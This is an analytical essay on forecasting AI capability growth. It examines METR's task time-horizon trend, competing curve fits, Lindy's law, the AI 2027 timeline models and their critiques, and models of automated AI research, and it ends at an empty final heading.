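Here p is the system's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b is a slope. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50 percent. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 0.7. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the right side is −1.4 and the chance of success is about 20 percent. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, and the chance is about 80 percent, so this system's 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes.

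Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't guarantee that the points will fall on a line.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish much sooner. A system with that horizon can reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, like a freelancer, and an employee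 who already knows the program could often do the same job much faster.

### The series and the break of 2024

The table gives some of METR's estimates. The four oldest models, apart from GPT-4, come from the first version of the task suite.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
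| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and about every three months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. METR's first paper gave a doubling time of seven months for the whole series. After extending the task suite, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days using data from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A forecaster therefore has to decide where the trend begins before extending it.

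The usual explanation for the faster pace is the arrival of reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that suits coding because a computer can check each attempt. On this account, the series had a trend break in 2024 with a known cause.

But the break was hard to see at first. In August 2025, almost a year after o1-preview, Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 historically. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. He had thought developers might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, and they had not. Someone using METR's January 2026 figures would have reported a doubling time a third shorter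 than his.

The cause also gives a reason to expect growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post that followed the January update, estimates growth at about 10x a year now and about 3x before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute. Suppose a developer uses 1 percent of its compute for reinforcement learning, and that amount grows tenfold every year while total compute grows fourfold. The share grows 2.5 times a year and reaches 39 percent after four years. A year later it is close to 100 percent, and from then on compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total. This forecast of a break in the trend relies on knowledge of the inputs and needs no theory of intelligence.

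Forecast dates depend heavily on the doubling time. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, when METR published its result for Mythos Preview. A person works about 167 hours in a month, which is 10.4 times as long, so reaching a one-month horizon would take about 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 24 months | April 2028 |
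| 4 months | 8x | 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| 89 days | 17x | 10 months | March 2027 |

If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was 32 hours, each date would come one doubling time earlier, which is seven months in the first row and three in the last. So the rate matters more than the starting point here, as it did in Bio Anchors.

### When the tasks run out

METR wrote "at least 16 hours" because its suite has few tasks longer than that. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

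When a system completes almost every task, its estimated time horizon depends on the few long tasks it fails. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. In March 2026 METR also fixed a statistical mistake that had raised some recent horizons, in some cases by about a quarter, which is about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

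In January 2026, Cotra, who had written the Bio Anchors report and has since joined METR, forecast the time horizon for the end of the year. The longest measured so far was about five hours, and at the old rate of slightly less than two doublings a year it would grow to somewhat under 20. She saw signs of a faster recent trend and raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6. In early March, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

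If the horizon had grown steadily from five hours to 24, it would have reached 12 hours in July, about five months later than it did. Her caution was reasonable, because the faster trend covered only about two years of data. Still, she made the same kind of error in 2020, when she also started from a measured rate of progress and settled on too low a figure. She didn't take the 12-hour measurement literally, and its interval is so wide that it proves little by itself. The later result for Mythos Preview suggests her reassessment was right, although METR couldn't tell from its task suite whether any model had passed 24 hours.

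### Four shapes for the same points

Even a forecaster who knows the doubling time has to assume that it will stay the same. Constant doubling is a straight line on METR's graph, but the points might lie on the early part of a curve that bends up or down. In its 2025 paper, METR found that a curve that rises by the same number of minutes each year fitted badly, and so did a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a certain date. METR rejects a logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off, because it has seen no slowing. It adds that when such a curve is fitted to the early part alone, small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings.

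The statistician Jonas Moss made a more thorough comparison in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). He borrowed a model from educational testing, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks. He assumed that a task's average difficulty rises with the logarithm of its length, but allowed tasks of the same length to differ. He then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time:

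- linear, in which the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate
- quadratic, in which the doubling speeds up
- a power law, which can speed up or slow down
- a saturating curve with a ceiling

All four fitted about equally well. On a standard score for how well a model predicts data left out of the fit, they differed by at most about six points, which Moss considered too little to choose between them. The linear version gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's, but the four forecasts differed widely. The table shows the mean dates at which the 50 percent horizon would reach one month and 125 years, with 95 percent intervals for the one-month dates.

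| Shape | One month | Interval | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never |

These dates are later than those in the work-month example, partly because Moss's data ended before Opus 4.6. He may also have counted a month as about 730 hours, since a five-hour horizon in November 2025 that doubles every 4.3 months would reach 167 hours in September 2027 and 730 hours in June 2028.

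An invented example shows why such different curves can fit the same data. Suppose one curve has gone through 3x doublings after x years and another has gone through 2.4x + 0.3x². Both reach six doublings after two years. After one year they are 0.3 doublings apart, a factor of 1.2, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model. After five years they are 4.5 doublings apart, a factor of about 23. Better measurements of the first two years would help only if they were accurate to within a few percent, and the human times alone are far less certain than that.

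Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a certain date. The data hardly changed his initial estimate of that date, so they contain almost no information about it. Within the power-law family, he found no support for growth that slows down gradually, although the saturating curve, which has a ceiling, fitted as well as the rest.

In a reply to the post, a METR researcher objected that the series goes back to GPT-2, and said he expected only a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit all of it. Moss refitted his models to the full series and again found almost no difference in their scores. He also found a visible kink at about the point where the new data begin, which none of the smooth curves fit well. The longer series shows that the rate has changed at least once, which a single curve through all the points hides, but it doesn't show which curve is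 right.

The discussion also showed that the horizon's level is uncertain at higher reliability. METR had estimated an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss got 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length. His estimate was lower because he found a wide spread in difficulty, and hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR's researchers answered that their simpler curve already allows for much of this spread, and Moss withdrew his claim that their curve describes only tasks of typical difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. He said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times measured on people.

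### A sigmoid that levelled off too early

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, then levels off. Its growth stops speeding up and begins to slow at the inflection point. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so by this curve the slowdown had already begun.

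They also proposed a reason in their second model, where a system's horizon is its base ability, which comes from size and training data, multiplied by a factor for its ability to reason. Each follows its own sigmoid. They put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this view, the straight line on METR's graph consists of two curves, and reasoning began to rise as base ability levelled off.

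They prove a theorem about such products. If three technologies each double the horizon every year and run out one at a time, the horizon grows eightfold a year at first, then fourfold, then twofold, and then stops growing. Growth continues only if somebody finds a new technology before the last one runs out. In this simple version the rate can only fall, whereas METR's series sped up after 2024. Their fitted model avoids this conflict because it includes reasoning only for the models that have it.

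Their evidence for the sigmoid is its mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison means very little, because they fitted the sigmoid to the untransformed horizons, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Suppose a curve predicts 120 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160 minutes, and two minutes for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds. The errors are as follows.

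| Model | Predicted by the curve | Measured | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent model | 120 minutes | 160 minutes | 1,600 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 | 2 minutes | 2 seconds | 4 | 35 |

The first error is 400 times as large as the second in minutes, but the second is about 200 times as large as the first in doublings. A curve that minimises errors in minutes therefore has to pass close to the last few models, but it can miss the early ones by large factors and barely increase its total error. METR's line, fitted in doublings, has to stay close to the whole series. Each curve fits better on the measure its makers chose, and the sigmoid also has an extra parameter. Ge and the Bastanis concede that the comparison is unfair.

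Newer models soon provided a better test. A sigmoid is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the June 2025 inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the suite used then, so the ceiling is at most about four and a half hours. METR had already measured a longer horizon by 9 February 2026, the date on the preprint. It had added Opus 4.5 to its graph in December 2025, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives that model's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the preprint's date.

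The paper's model with separate curves for base ability and reasoning did little better, but METR's original trend was also too low. The two forecasts were similar until July 2026. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have risen from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to about seven hours by then, less than half of what METR had reported for Mythos Preview in May.

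Ge and the Bastanis wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They didn't claim that their own forecast was rigorous, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Moss's results support them on the fragility, since a curve with a ceiling fitted his data as well as the others did. They also pointed out that a forecaster would need to know whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and wrote that only knowledge of the field can answer this. But they got their own date for the slowdown by fitting curves that included no data on compute, spending or research methods.

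### Lindy's law

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses the paper as his leading example of people expecting a trend to flatten right when they are looking at it. In his other examples, the United Nations kept predicting that steep declines in birth rates would ease, and forecasters kept predicting that solar installations would level off. For a trend whose causes nobody understands, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a process will, on average, continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

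The rule follows from an assumption about timing. Suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. If the trend is seven years old and will end within two more years, its whole life is less than nine years, so more than 7/9 of it has passed. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. In general

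chance of ending within s years = s / (t + s)

where t is the trend's present age. The chance reaches 50 percent when s equals t, so the median forecast for a seven-year-old trend is seven more years. (The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long lives.) Alexander gets his 22 percent by assuming a Pareto distribution, which leads to this formula, and admits that he doesn't know what the assumption means for AI.

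He counts from 2019, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. It affects the answer a great deal.

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 12.5% | 58% |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 17% |

All three dates are defensible, but they belong to different trends. The first is for the improvement of neural networks with more training compute, the second for the growth of METR's horizons, and the third for that growth at its present rate. A forecaster who uses the 89-day doubling time is extending the third trend, so the age to put into the formula is two years. The 22 percent is based on the age of an older trend, so combining it with the 89-day doubling time overstates how long the fast growth is likely to last.

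Alexander's example of the airspeed record raises the same difficulty. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their limits, and the record kept rising because new types of engine replaced old ones. Eventually nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type, and the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An observer in the turbojet era could have measured how long the turbojet had been improving or how long the record had been rising. Ge and the Bastanis think AI is in the same position, with reasoning as the equivalent of a second type of engine.

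The law also covers speedups, since Alexander describes it as a forecast of how long a mysterious trend will last before it "changes shape". In early 2024 METR's trend was five years old, and the formula gave a 17 percent chance of a change within a year. The trend did change, and progress sped up. The 22 percent is therefore the chance of a break in either direction, so the chance of a slowdown must be smaller.

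It is also doubtful that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, because people tend to study trends once they have become impressive, which may be late. Alexander picked his examples of premature pessimism because they were wrong, so they can't show how often pessimistic forecasts are wrong. The forecast that solar would supply 20 percent of energy by 2027 was too optimistic because it assumed that growth would continue.

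Still, Lindy's law is a good answer to someone who has no model but feels sure that the trend will end soon. The law gives the seven-year-old trend a 22 percent chance of ending within two years, so a critic who says it will probably end by then needs a reason to raise that chance above 50 percent. The argument about reinforcement learning's share of compute is that kind of reason, but the observation that every exponential ends eventually is not, because the formula already accounts for it. The same answer also applies to an optimist who feels sure that the trend will last another decade, since the law gives this only a 41 percent chance.

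### What equal steps on the scale mean

All of these forecasts treat each doubling of the time horizon as the same achievement, wherever it falls on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether it is. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, shared by all systems, and fitted it to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks.

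The curve was close to straight in most places but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes people 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes them three, so a system that improves slightly can pass through the whole range quickly. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of GPT-4's era.

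The flat region probably doesn't explain the faster growth since 2024, even though leading systems were leaving it then. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, so the speed-up should appear in them too. METR's horizons hardly show the distortion because METR fits a straight line through the flat region. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability with partly wrong labels in minutes.

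The more serious problem for forecasts is that nobody has measured the scale beyond about 30 hours, which is how long people take on the suite's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay straight beyond that. If it is flat between a week and a month, a small improvement could move the horizon from one to the other very quickly. If it gets steeper, because month-long projects need abilities that day-long ones don't, the horizon could stall while the systems kept improving as fast as before. More data on tasks under 30 hours would not show which is true.

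Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*. He argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" require a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and that no such scale exists for AI ability. He is right that nobody can show that progress in 2025 was twice as large as in 2023, except as measured on the graph. But even without equal units of ability, we can forecast when the horizon will reach 167 hours if it keeps following its past trend. Nguyen and Fithian give a specific reason why the trend may not continue.

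### New measurements in November 2026

METR extended its suite in the autumn and published the results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that a computer cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. In one task, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, AI systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

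The same month brought evidence of a possible second break. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and concluded that its models were improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They measured this on a general index of ability rather than on time horizons. The range of uncertainty ran from 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.)

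The data from public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. A lasting change of rate looks more likely only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The difference matters more the further ahead one looks. With a doubling time of four months, a horizon ten doublings away would take 40 months to reach. A single jump worth one doubling would shorten that to 36 months, and a permanently doubled rate would shorten it to 20.

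Outsiders can't check which is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. If they are right, the faster pace should last only as long as spending keeps growing, but if AI help is the main cause, each improvement could speed up the next.

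Naam mainly objects that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's graph are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the difference was expected, because METR's times come from people new to the work, while a company's researchers know their own projects and finish faster.

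The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show faster progress than Naam's emphasis suggests. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a 50 percent time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. That is only slightly slower than recent trends on METR's tasks.

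On the same two curves, the 80 percent horizon was 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly grew. These figures are less certain because they come from extending the curves to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If they are roughly right, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. METR has found nearly the same trend for its 50 and 80 percent horizons, and assumes that horizons at higher success rates follow it too. That may be false in real research, and a company that wants to leave a job to an AI system cares about the higher rates.

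METR's forecasters have seven years of data, but the growth rate has already changed once, and the latest measurements are the least certain. They can name some of the inputs to the trend, such as reinforcement learning and AI help with research, though Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence about AI help with research. The trend could break because of the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning or because progress needs another breakthrough. Because the scale is in human time, forecasters can easily choose a target level, such as a month of work, but nobody has shown that a system with a one-month horizon could do an employee's job for a month.

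## AI 2027 and forecasts that add a causal model to a trend

Time horizons have grown at a pace set mostly by human researchers. If AI systems take over much of that research, the pace may change, and past horizons can't show by how much. To allow for this, a forecaster has to add a causal model to the trend. The best-known attempt is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others.

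Alexander summarises the AI 2027 scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. The resulting AI speeds up research further, and superintelligence soon follows. The scenario has two endings, and humanity survives in only one. The authors' median dates were later than the scenario's, but they thought 2027 was a realistic possibility.

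### From a time horizon to a date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the first big step, a superhuman coder, would happen, with help from the forecasting company FutureSearch. A company that had a superhuman coder could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. On its website, *AI 2027* calls the superhuman coder the last stage that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

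Their simpler method extends METR's trend in 80 percent horizons until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.

| Parameter | Central value | 80 percent range | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | none | METR's measurement |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years; Jurkovic: 1.5 months | 1 month to 1,200 years; 16 hours to 2 years | judgement |
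| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | judgement, based on measured trends |
| Chance that doublings speed up, stay constant or slow down | Lifland: 45, 45, 10 percent; Jurkovic: 40, 50, 10 percent | – | judgement |
| Change from one doubling time to the next, if not constant | 10 percent | none | judgement |
| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months | judgement, based on past prices |
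| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months | judgement |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research from AI in 2025 | about 1.1x | 1.03x to 1.3x | judgement |

Only the first number is a plain measurement, and the two forecasters disagree about the target level by a factor of 80. A work-year has about 2,000 hours, so Jurkovic's target is 250 hours, ten doublings above 15 minutes. Lifland's is 20,000 hours, a little over 16 doublings. If each doubling takes a fraction *a* less time than the one before, and the first takes T months, then n doublings take

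time = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

With T = 4.5 and *a* = 0.1, the targets fall on these dates:

| Growth | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Constant doubling time | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent more time | March 2031 | March 2039 |

These dates do not account for AI speeding up research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the multiplier on algorithmic research would rise steadily from about 1.1x to a much higher value, 8.5x in one of their examples, by the time the superhuman coder arrives. They treated algorithms as half of progress and assumed that the other half, growth in computing power, would be unaffected. With those numbers, the speed-up cuts the wait to about 52 percent of its original length. This guess about AI's effect on research shortens Lifland's accelerating case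 from about 40 months, after the adjustments for cost and internal models, to 21 months, or the end of 2026.

They preferred a second method, which starts from the date when AI roughly matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. It then adds the time AI needs to handle what RE-Bench lacks, such as very large programs and work without quick feedback. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and FutureSearch's to about 75. The forecasters disagreed most about how long AI would take to learn to work without ready-made tests. Jurkovic estimated 3 months, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18. After adjusting for politics and other outside factors, their medians for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

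### titotal's critique

The most thorough criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. It goes through the equations and the code, and its most important objection is to the accelerating curve. In the formula above, (1 − a)^n approaches zero as n grows, so even infinitely many doublings take only T/a, which is 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, and the starting point and the target hardly matter. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date, although the median moved to 2035. Yet the forecasters had put no uncertainty on the 10 percent value of a, which causes this.

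Lifland and Jurkovic had given several reasons to expect acceleration. One was that people find it harder to go from one-day projects to two-day projects than from one month to two, which takes few new skills. titotal doubted that this applies to language models, because there are far more tutorials and examples for short tasks than for long ones. Another reason was that horizons had grown faster since 2024, though that might have been a one-off. A third was that a superhuman system should be able to do tasks of any length, but Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that this holds under METR's definition.

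They also argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them. titotal pointed out that this counts against acceleration, because it makes progress look faster than it is. If a company releases one model seven months after finishing it and the next after one month, the release dates are six months closer together than the completion dates. The authors withdrew the argument.

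titotal then ran the speed-up equation backwards. It implied that research in 2025 was going 66 percent faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI was adding only 3 to 30 percent. In December 2025 the authors reported a bug that explains this. They had meant to interpolate the part of the multiplier above 1, and the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the example above should have given 1.87x, but the code gave 3.06x. Run backwards, the faulty version falls below 1, as if AI had once slowed research down, while the intended version approaches 1. The authors estimated that the bug had made their median about nine months too early.

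titotal's other findings were about presentation. The published graph of accelerating horizons did not come from the model. The forecasters had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. titotal also drew six curves that could each claim to fit METR's data, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. Two of them reached Jurkovic's target in mid-2026, and no superhuman coder arrived.

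Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, and conceded that their choice of accelerating function was fairly arbitrary. An updated version treated the 10 percent as uncertain and moved Lifland's model medians to 2029 and 2030. They did not accept that a forecaster should leave out a factor for lack of data, since that amounts to assuming its effect is zero. They also said that someone who agreed with the rest of the model should give a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 more than a 10 percent chance, even if they were certain that horizons have no built-in tendency to accelerate.

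The AI 2027 forecasters were also right not to trust a free fit to the RE-Bench scores. titotal showed that such a fit levels off near the scores already reached, and the forecasters replied that human reference solutions scored 1.0, about twice that level. By the end of 2025 the best AI score was 1.13. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* similarly objects that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. But these replies don't answer titotal's main criticism, which is that the simulations and graphs could easily lead readers to think the forecast date came from data, when it came mostly from judgement. The forecasters have since acknowledged this in a disclaimer.

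### Whether the later steps are plausible

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the whole scenario as science fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. Calling it science fiction doesn't show which step fails. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, thinks AI would need many more practical skills to handle the complexity of real life, and that institutional inertia would delay any large change to society.

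Murray's second point affects AI research less than other work, because an AI company can change how it operates faster than a hospital can. His first point applies to both. Another reason to be sceptical of any detailed chain of events is that the probabilities of its steps multiply. If a scenario needs four successive steps, and each has a 60 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole scenario has a 13 percent chance. The AI 2027 team's later estimates are similarly cautious. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave only a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding.

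That model is the subject of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), named after the organisation that Kokotajlo leads. It has three stages. First an automated coder replaces a company's whole coding staff. Then AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the last stage AI improves itself without people. With Lifland's central parameters, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, while the accelerating version of the old one had put it in January 2027. The five years break down roughly as follows:

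- AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives (2 years).
- Computing power and staff grow more slowly (1 year).
- Research needs computing power for experiments, as well as labour (1 year).
- Other parameters changed, mostly those for the growth of horizons (1 year).

The project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. The largest change came partly from fixing the bug and partly from dropping a hidden assumption that software never becomes harder to improve. In the old model, if AI doubled researchers' output, progress was permanently twice as fast.

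### Why the feedback loop matters so much

Once AI does all the research, progress depends on how good the AI already is. A simple equation for this is

dA/dt = c × A^p

where A is the AI's ability, c is a constant and p measures the returns to ability. A better AI does more research, which raises p. It has also used up the easier ideas, which lowers p. If p is exactly 1, every doubling of ability takes the same time. Otherwise each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

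| Returns p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 | Time for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 0.70 | 26 months | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.07 | 0.95 | 34 months | 8 years | 13 years |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 36 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.93 | 1.05 | 38 months | 13 years | 33 years |
| 0.74 | 1.20 | 44 months | 26 years | 187 years |

With returns of 1.07, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 years, so something outside the equation, such as the physical limits of computing, would have to stop the growth. With returns of 0.93, progress keeps slowing. The two paths are less than four months apart after three doublings, so telling them apart early would require a very accurate measurement of p.

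The first and last rows are close to the AI Futures Project's own estimates. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the December 2025 model, the central estimate is that each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, if research taste is the only thing that improves. The project gives a 38 percent chance that doublings get shorter and a 17 percent chance that they shorten at least as fast as in AI 2027. The estimate combines how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a typical researcher's, how fast AI improves at choosing experiments, and how fast good ideas get harder to find. Nobody has directly measured how fast AI improves at choosing experiments, so the project inferred it from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other skills.

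Progress can continue even with returns below one, because companies keep adding computing power. Partly for this reason, Lifland's model still gives a 43 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive within three years of fully automated coding.

### A model with eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he points out that a single parameter, for how much easier or harder successive horizon doublings become, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model leaves time horizons out:

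dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and to computing power, and β measures how quickly software gets harder to improve. People work only on tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, people have twice as much time for each remaining task, and if it does 90 percent, they have ten times as much. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100 percent.

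Kwa calls the numbers "basically educated guesses". The time required depends heavily on the steepness of the S-curve. To go from automating half of research to automating 99 percent, AI needs about 1,000 times more effective compute at the steep end of his range and about 240 million times more at the shallow end. Software efficiency now grows about 5x a year and computing power 2.6x, so effective compute grows about 13x. If that rate held, the transition would take about 2.7 years in the steep case and 7.5 years in the shallow one.

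Kwa's model contains a feedback loop, but the loop fades for all the parameter values he allows. When f is close to 100 percent, and staff and computing power stay constant, the model reduces to the simpler equation with p = 1 + αv − β, where v is the steepness of the S-curve. Within his ranges, p is at most 0.93, with the highest α and v and the lowest β. His median date for 99 percent automation is still 2032, because computing power keeps growing.

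So AI could take over most AI research within a decade without an accelerating loop. The loop matters most for what happens afterwards. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His date is close to the AI Futures Project's, which suggests that the arithmetic is sound. The agreement is weaker evidence that the dates are right, because he based his model on theirs and took his parameters partly from other forecasts of the same kind.

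### How the scenario has done so far

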